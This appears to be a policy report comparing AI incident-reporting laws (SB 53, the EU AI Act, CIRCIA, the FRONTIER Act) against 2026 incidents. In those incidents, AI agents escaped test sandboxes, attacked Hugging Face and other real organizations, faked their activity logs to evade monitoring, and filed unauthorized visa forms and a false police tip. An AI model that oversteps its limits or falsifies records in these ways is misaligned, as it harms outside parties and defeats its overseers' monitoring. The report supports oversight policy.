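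Fear of punishment probably explains only part of under-reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that found strong links between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A doctor may not recognize a drug reaction, or may think one more report won't matter. Immunity wouldn't help in either case, but training, clear examples and a short form might.

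Drug companies have a stronger motive to hide bad news. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. Officials who only counted reports would have thought these companies were complying. This is a reason to let officials see AI developers' underlying logs, since a developer could describe Larch's attack on the hospital as "unexpected network activity" and still file on time.

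The 94% figure may not apply to AI developers, because a developer may have a complete record of its agent's actions, while a doctor has to guess whether a drug caused a rash. But Hazell and Shakir's method would still work well for AI. If auditors searched a random sample of a company's logs and found 20 reportable events, of which the company had reported 12, officials could estimate that it fails to report 40% of such events.

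### Cyber reporting under CIRCIA

Before CIRCIA, the US government mostly relied on companies to volunteer information about cyberattacks. Congress passed the law in 2022 after major attacks, including one through the software company SolarWinds and one on the Colonial Pipeline (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). Covered organizations will have to report serious incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

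More than four years later, the duty is still not in force. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it, and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027.

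CIRCIA therefore provides a detailed design but no results, so nobody can yet say whether its limits on the use of reports make companies more candid. It also shows the risk of leaving essential terms to later rules, as Moran's AI bill would.

The delay came partly from the size of the task. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Commenters objected that the agency would be overwhelmed by low-impact reports and would collect sensitive information from victims (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The agency has also lost many of the people who might read the reports. Figures from a November hearing put its workforce nearly 1,000 below the January 2025 level, although it has begun hiring again (MeriTalk, *White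 House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*).

CIRCIA uses a milder response than a large fine when a company fails to report. Under the U.S. Code, CISA may first ask the company for the missing information. If that fails, it can issue a subpoena, and it must publish the number of requests and subpoenas. An AI law could also require a published count. The count would give the public some sign of whether officials were pursuing missing reports, without revealing their contents.

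### What AI developers would do with these protections

CIRCIA mainly protects the victims of attacks. A hospital that reports a break-in has usually suffered a crime, so it seems fair to promise that its report won't lead to a penalty. When Larch is the intruder, the developer filing the report is the source of the harm. If Congress copied CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use into an AI law, officials might learn from the developer's report that Larch was dangerous but be unable to use the report to restrict it.

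Confidentiality also offers less protection when few companies report. ASRS can hide one pilot among more than 100,000 reports a year. If six frontier developers filed nine reports in a year, and one described an attack on a hospital by a model released in May, anyone who followed the industry could name the developer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests grouping reports into categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number. With only nine reports, the categories might have to be as vague as "unauthorized action", and readers would learn almost nothing from them.

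Officials would do better to promise to control who reads a report than to promise anonymity. They could warn affected organizations at once, publish a summary after the developer had fixed the flaw, and withhold the exact wording that got past a filter. The public would then learn which company was involved, which would do some harm to its reputation, but attackers would not get instructions. CIRCIA requires the government to protect reports to at least its standard for "moderate impact" systems. A collection of working methods for attacking or misusing frontier models probably needs stronger protection.

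Developers also worry about what rivals might learn. A full report can reveal how a company trains its agents or what its next model can do, and sharing it with competitors may raise antitrust problems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research into legal safe harbors for good-faith sharing, and a dedicated organization to coordinate that sharing. Such an organization could warn that agents were exploiting a particular software flaw without naming the developer whose training had exposed it. Legislators would have to keep any antitrust safe harbor narrow, or companies could use safety meetings to discuss prices or release dates.

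Reporting rules are much easier to enforce in a small industry. A competent office could examine the logs of every frontier developer and get to know the engineers who keep them, whereas CISA could never audit 316,000 organizations every year. This should raise the chance of discovering an unreported incident well above what fines alone could achieve.

Officials' power to suspend a model may discourage candid reporting more than anything else. Suppose reports stay confidential, but a report of the hospital attack has a 30% chance of leading officials to suspend Larch for a month, which would cost its developer $100 million. The expected cost of reporting rises by $30 million, to $40.1 million. Hiding the attack costs 0.5 × ($20 million + $1 million + $30 million), or $25.5 million, because the developer risks suspension only if someone discovers the attack. The developer is again better off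 staying silent unless the fine exceeds $30.2 million. A law that lets officials act on reports therefore needs much larger penalties for concealment, or a much better chance of detecting it, than a law that only collects reports.

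## Would these duties have caught the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had sent other organizations false information or broken into their systems. Five of these cases are documented well enough to compare with SB 53, the EU's AI Act, the federal definition of a control incident and Moran's bill.

Only SB 53 and the AI Act were law at the time. If the federal definition and Moran's bill had also applied, and the Commerce Department had already designated the models involved, the bill would probably have covered three of the five cases and the federal definition would probably have covered at least three, perhaps all five. California officials say that SB 53 did not cover even the most serious case.

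### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an isolated environment and with some safeguards turned off so that the results would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model found a way onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They were among some 1,200 that had found a message board where agents were sharing information.

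Hugging Face shut out the intruders by itself and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own network. On 20 July its staff contacted Hugging Face about credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. This was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

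Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's conclusion is easy to follow for three of SB 53's four categories, since there were no reported injuries and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs,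 which could well count as deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published that finding.

The episode would also have to show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines. The agents' ability to take over another company's servers and falsify the record of what they did is some evidence of that risk. An official could reply that the agents were trying to get test answers and that OpenAI had removed safeguards it uses in its products. The Office's reading is defensible, but the statute does not require it.

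OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to this summer's incidents at all. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was commercially available, but OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that drove most of the attack. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting.

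The federal definition and Moran's bill are much easier to apply. Nobody told the agents to leave their test environment or attack Hugging Face. Moran's exclusion for tests would not exempt OpenAI, because it was already selling one of the two models.

### The files on an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. By that account, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access, depending on the date in August, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

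SB 53 would not have required a report, because reading files does not injure anyone and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU duty might have applied if the access had breached EU rules on personal data, but the files were on an Australian government system, so those rules may not have protected them.

Opening the files was probably a control incident if nobody had told the agent to do it. Moran's bill would probably treat it as an attempt to gain unauthorized access. But OpenAI would have had to tell only the US Commerce Department, not the Australian agency that held the files.

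### The three organizations breached by Anthropic's models

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that during internal tests of its models' hacking ability, the models had entered the systems of three real organizations. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models treated the real systems as targets in the exercise. According to Anadolu Agency, the evaluations dated back to April. Anthropic appears to have discovered the breaches on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Casar uses that date in a letter asking whether anyone had noticed anything unusual earlier.

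OpenAI's agents had to break out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic had left its models a way out and told them to attack. Whether those models' actions were uninstructed, as the federal definition requires, is therefore debatable. Anthropic could say that the models did as it asked and that the mistake was its own. But it plainly meant the attacks to stay inside the simulation, and an implicit limit can be enough to make actions beyond it uninstructed.

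KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also worked out how to reach the wider internet, apparently without being told to.

SB 53 would not have required a report on the three breaches, which caused no known injury and involved no known deception of Anthropic. Moran's bill would probably have required a report for any of the models Anthropic was already selling. For the research model, Anthropic could have argued that the behavior arose only in a test designed to provoke it.

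Whether the EU duty would have applied depends on how serious the breaches were and whether the Act covers internal tests. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic explains that companies test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. A law limited to models on the market could therefore miss some of the most surprising incidents.

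### The visa applications and the false tip

PJ Media, a conservative outlet, reports in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) that an Anthropic model submitted 19 of 20 visa applications in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and the last in May 2026. Anthropic disclosed them to officials on 8 October 2026, about 14 months after the first batch and five months after the last application. The article attributes the dates to a State Department official.

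The false police tip came from a test on 18 July. A Claude model found a website that took tips about an unsolved murder, invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. The site's spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The company said the model seemed to have been producing example content for its task, without trying to mislead anyone.

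Neither event comes close to the harms listed in SB 53 or the AI Act. With a weaker spam filter, detectives might have questioned an innocent person who matched the invented description, but even that would probably not have been a critical safety incident.

Hoefer seems right that the visa applications look like a control incident, because the model had permission to use only a practice form. The tip also went to an outside organization without anyone's instruction. But one message that a spam filter stopped may not be "significant".

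Moran's bill fits both cases poorly. The forms were open to the public, so the model did not need unauthorized access to submit them. The visa applications might qualify if the practice form counted as a safeguard that the model got around. The tip could have deceived the police, but the bill's behavior category covers only deception of a model's operators or evaluators.

### Dates and results compared

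| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Three organizations | Evaluations dating back to April 2026 | Apparently 23 July | Public, 30 July | Up to about four months |
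| Visa applications | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Probably during a review that began in July 2026 | US officials, 8 October | About 14 and 5 months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | 81 days |

The next table shows whether each incident would have been reportable. "Interpretation" means the answer depends on how officials read the definition, and "jurisdiction" means it depends on whether the law covers the model or the place.

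| Incident | SB 53 | EU duty | Federal control incident | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Officials say no. Interpretation: faked logs might meet the deception category | Yes, and OpenAI filed. Jurisdiction: experts dispute the Act's reach | Yes: agents left the test environment and attacked without instruction | Yes: agents got around safeguards and gained unauthorized access |
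| Medicare portal | No: no injury or known deception of OpenAI | Doubtful. Interpretation: how serious the breach was. Jurisdiction: Australian files | Probably: the files were off limits | Probably: unauthorized access |
| Three organizations | No: no known injury or deception of Anthropic | Interpretation: how serious the breaches were. Jurisdiction: internal tests | Interpretation: Anthropic told the models to attack, but only in a simulation | Probably. Interpretation: the test exclusion might cover the research model |
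| Visa applications | No: no injury, and most came before the act | No: no serious harm | Probably: the model had permission only for a practice form | Interpretation: whether the practice form was a safeguard |
| False police tip | No: no injury or known deception of Anthropic | No: no serious harm | Interpretation: whether a blocked tip is significant | Probably not: the tip was not aimed at operators or evaluators |

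### What the companies filed

Public accounts confirm an incident report under either law in only one of the five cases, Hugging Face. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. If OpenAI became aware of its role on 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack fell on 25 July.

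ABC Color linked OpenAI's EU report to a different incident, in which OpenAI agents took over part of a German website for software developers. Four security researchers found that 3,103 agents made 14,666 changes to the site between 11 May and 2 July, using its pages to store results and leave messages for one another. Some agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI did not report this incident and that its EU report concerned Hugging Face. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it distinguishes the two incidents.

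A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI also filed no formal report on its agents' use of RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed this use in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

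Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. Such a reading is possible because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. Companies can still report borderline cases, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

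By 1 September the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the AI Office considered the companies' voluntary documents about Hugging Face and the three organizations insufficient. The requests show that the Office is looking into the incidents, but they do not show that either company broke the law.

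Even less information is available from California. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so a company could have filed one without the public knowing. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but that does not establish that it used California's reporting channel.

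OpenAI's research model was for internal use only, so the company may have mentioned the model's escapes in the regular summaries of internal risks, also confidential, that it sends to Cal OES.

### What the harm threshold left out

Late amendments narrowed SB 53 by limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Without the requirement of death or injury, the attack on Hugging Face would fit the loss-of-control category. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

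The threshold also weakens one reason for having the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and argues that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state instead learned about the year's most serious known incident from announcements by the companies involved.

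The case for covering small events is weaker, but the visa applications offer some support. In August 2025, 11 months before the attack on Hugging Face, a model left a practice task for a real website. From a report of the few incomplete forms, officials could have learned that developers' tests were reaching real systems and asked other developers whether the same thing was happening, though they could not have predicted a cyberattack.

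### When the clock could have started

OpenAI could have recognized a reportable event well before 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that agents were breaking out of their test environments. The table uses dates from OpenAI's technical report to show when the company would have had to report if the deadline had been counted from each sign.

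| What OpenAI's staff found | Date | Due after 72 hours | Due after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Around 26 May | 29 May | 2 June |
| Agents using the message board and an internal service to move around the network | 27 June | 30 June | 4 July |
| Signs that someone had taken administrator control of that service | 5 July | 8 July | 12 July |
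| Evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 23 July | 27 July |

If the signs from late May had triggered Moran's seven-day rule, the Commerce Department would have received a report 39 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the seven days had started only on 20 July, the report could have arrived six days after the public found out. The May signs would probably have qualified by themselves, because the agents were already getting around their restrictions and the bill does not require an outside victim.

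However, the employees who saw the signs may not have been the ones who would decide whether to report them. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders took the compromised service offline, but hacking tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. If a law counted only what senior managers knew, the reporting period might not have begun on any of the first three dates.

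It is still unclear exactly what OpenAI knew and when. The company invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Mission Local reports that the two groups also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A government with power to demand records would not have to accept those limits.

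Anthropic found most of the incidents it disclosed in October by searching for them. In July it began reviewing transcripts of old hacking tests, then widened the search to many other cases in which Claude could have reached the internet. If it had stopped after the hacking tests, it might never have found the visa applications or the false tip, and a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would then never have started. Casar's office has asked Anthropic whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs from the tests that led to the three breaches.

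Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would help with attacks like the one on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the visa applications or the tip, because the models submitted public forms and bypassed no security.

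### Incidents that outsiders noticed first

Hugging Face detected its attacker before OpenAI did, but could not confidently identify it. Its investigation found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used to store material. OpenAI had separate evidence from 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If both companies had reported to the same office, officials might have connected their evidence a few days before 20 July. That would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which had already stopped the attack, but it could help a victim that was still losing data.

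Outside researchers also found the activity on the German website and RubyGems. Agents had made thousands of edits to the German site's pages, where anyone could study them.

Other incidents leave less for outsiders to find. The false tip to Philadelphia's police website looked like ordinary spam. The State Department might not have known from the visa forms alone that an AI model had submitted them. SB 53's channel for reports from the public would do little in such cases, because the recipients did not know there was an AI incident to report.

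A developer that has disclosed no incidents may still have had some. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that others might have had them too. By September, Meta had also disclosed that its AI had gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

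## Which safety-review measures have Democrats in Congress backed instead of a ban?

Several Democrats in Congress would let companies keep building more capable frontier AI models under closer scrutiny. In the House, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has proposed audits and incident reports, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California have outlined a SAFE AI Act, and Sam Liccardo of California favors disclosure and third-party auditing. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants outside evaluations, and Mark Kelly of Arizona wants independent examiners inside the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representatives Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari instead want a ban on superintelligence.

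Both groups think the matter is urgent. In late November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that the companies' most powerful models could not be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected several senators' reactions. Kelly called for safeguards and examiners "now", while Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress must step up, but neither endorsed a particular measure in the remarks Mills quotes.

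Some politicians, such as Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, support both a ban and safety reviews. These positions are compatible because a ban could apply to superintelligence while audits cover all less capable systems.

The measures short of a ban have more visible Republican support. Jay Obernolte of California leads the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, Celeste Maloy of Utah has joined Beyer and Jacobs on their outline, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has a testing bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

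### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican sponsors (Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin) and three Democratic sponsors (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam). The bill (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

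| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a risk framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
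| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed evaluator |

California's SB 53 classifies developers as large based only on their revenue. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending, so it would cover a laboratory with rich investors and few customers. A company that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under California's law.

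A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with half the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

A large developer's risk framework would have to explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. SB 53 requires a similar document but sets no particular standard for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements. Their strictness would depend heavily on the administration, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary.

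The auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has the same four parts as California's, but developers would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody got hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have been reportable. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it had not lost control of an agent it could still switch off.

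A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Larch's attack on the replica power network would not trigger either deadline, since its testers had told it to attack. The result should appear in the public report on Larch when the developer released the model. If the developer was large and was already using Larch internally, the result should also appear before then in a confidential summary.

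The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. A developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million, which would make reporting the hospital attack cheaper than hiding it, even if reports were public.

### The licensed evaluators

An annual compliance audit can't show whether a developer's framework is any good. For the largest developers, the bill adds independent verification organizations that would judge the framework's quality. The Under Secretary would license these organizations.

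An evaluator would assess the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften them first. The company would have 14 days to send the evaluator a plan for fixing any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the evaluator would have to alert the Under Secretary within seven days. It would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

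Under the bill, evaluators would judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larch brings its customers $2 billion of benefits a year, and a week-long blackout would cost a city $5 billion. If Larch would cause one blackout every ten years, the expected harm is $500 million a year and Larch passes. If attackers get past its filter more often and cause a blackout every two years, the expected harm is $2.5 billion a year and Larch fails.

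The result in this example depends on how often the filter fails, which is hard to measure. The test also lets benefits to Larch's customers offset harm to people in the city who never used it. The bill does not cap the risk to any group, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of killing people.

Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He likes that it licenses evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, since both the models and the best ways of testing them will change. Applicants for a license would propose their own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's license if technology made its methods obsolete.

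Some of the tests don't exist yet, and flexibility doesn't solve that problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to a federal blueprint from OpenAI, pointing out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improving models, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would face the same difficulty. They might still catch a company that ignored its alarms or guarded its model weights badly, because that requires only ordinary security expertise.

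Developers would also choose their own evaluators, so a firm with a reputation for leniency might attract the most clients. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring rules on conflicts of interest and by generally revoking an evaluator's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But it would also shield evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Firms might refuse the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but this shield means an evaluator whose carelessness contributed to a catastrophe could lose its license but wouldn't owe damages.

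The evaluations would take a while to begin. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first evaluator able to take a client on 1 April 2028, the existing very large developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one. Until then, officials would have to rely mostly on the developers' own reports and the compliance audits.

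### Trahan's revisions in November

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a stronger FRONTIER Act. It would expand the reporting duty to cover near misses, deception of developers and events that a firm should have known about. It would also guarantee evaluators' access.

Adding near misses would fill a gap in the July bill. If nobody found Larch's weights on the open server, for example, there would be no unauthorized access and so nothing to report. The revision would probably cover the lapse, although the final text would have to define what counts as a near miss.

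The July bill copies SB 53's test for deception, so people could disagree about whether the faked logs in the Hugging Face attack were serious enough to report. A broader deception category could make clear that such cases must be reported, but without any severity test it could also cover trivial cheating, as Moran's bill might.

The revision would change when the deadline starts by covering events that a firm should have known about. Under the July bill, OpenAI could say that the warning signs its staff saw in late May did not yet give anyone reason to believe a reportable incident had occurred. The revision would let officials ask whether a careful developer would have recognized one.

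The access guarantee matters because the July bill could lead to disputes over what evaluators may see. The bill entitles them to records, staff and systems that are "reasonably necessary" for their work, subject to the developer's security rules. A developer could claim that an evaluator investigating an attack in July did not need logs from May. OpenAI set a similar limit when it invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach. A guarantee would help most if it let the evaluator decide which records were necessary.

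### Other ways to examine developers

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make the government responsible for testing. Biometric Update reports that developers above a set level of computing power would have to join a new evaluation program in the Department of Energy. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, they would have to submit their models for testing and approval before deployment, and hand over code, training data and model weights if the energy secretary asked. The penalty for deploying a model without complying would be $1 million a day.

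The program would also study loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and the labor market. It would assess whether models could become superintelligent and would recommend ways to manage or prevent that, including nationalization. Its scope is much wider than that of the FRONTIER Act, which covers only catastrophic risk.

Government testers don't need to please a client, and their testing could reveal what Larch can do before customers can use it. But the department would need to hire people who could keep up with the developers, and a government store of several companies' model weights would be an extremely attractive target for thieves. Officials could reduce that danger by testing models on the developers' premises. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill, which would assign reviews to the National Security Agency, raises the same questions about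 staff and security.

In November, Hickenlooper listed his priorities as robust third-party evaluation requirements, measures against national security threats and clear rules for holding AI companies accountable, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. He also proposed a Senate select committee to bring the work on AI together. Van Hollen supported the idea of a new committee, but Sanders did not immediately endorse it, and the Republican Ted Cruz said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense".

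Kelly's examiners would work inside the companies, where they could notice things that a twice-yearly visitor would miss. The FRONTIER Act requires ongoing assessment, but an evaluator that made only the minimum two reports a year could have finished one in early May and started the next in November, missing the whole period in which OpenAI's agents left their test environments. A resident examiner might have seen the staff's alerts in May and June. But examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its outlook, a problem that banking supervisors also face and can reduce by rotating staff.

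The SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revision are still outlines. They can show which duties their sponsors favor, but whether a duty applies often depends on the exact wording, as with SB 53's requirement of death or injury.

| Proposal | Backers | Stage | What it would add | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam (D); Obernolte, Houchin and Franklin (R) | Bill in House committees | Federal risk frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits and licensed evaluators | Meaning of "loss of control"; quality of the evaluators' tests |
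| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Trahan (D) | Outline | Reports of near misses, deception and events a firm should have known about; guaranteed access for evaluators | How serious an event must be; how much access |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (D); Maloy (R) | Outline | Federal safety measures short of a ban | Final statutory wording |
| Third-party evaluation | Hickenlooper (D) | Stated priority for 2027 | Required evaluations by outsiders | Who qualifies, and what follows a bad result |
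| Resident examiners | Kelly (D) | Public call in November 2026 | Independent examiners inside companies | Who employs them, and what they may do |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Blumenthal (D); Hawley (R) | Senate bill | Energy Department testing before deployment | Whether the department could staff and secure the program |

### Whether federal law should displace state law

The most divisive part of these proposals concerns state regulation. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use AI. The provision would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Trahan's office, it would have covered the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of another California law on watermarking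 AI content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The main argument for displacing state laws is that one set of rules is easier to follow. Houchin, quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, said that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete and could leave the country behind China. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, likewise presents a uniform national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork. But only three states have frontier safety laws so far, and New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's. A developer could meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest.

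Safety groups argued that Congress would give up too much by preempting state AI laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group ARI said that the draft turned the existing minimum into "a federal ceiling" and would keep states from responding to new harms. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify displacing state laws.

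The dispute also divided Democrats. According to Hendrix, Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Business groups including the Business Software Alliance supported the draft.

The July bill narrowed the provision, which would now displace state rules on developers' transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for their own AI purchases and apply general laws, such as those against fraud. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that supports mandatory audits, praised the bill's narrower displacement of state rules and its stronger audits in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, also backed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

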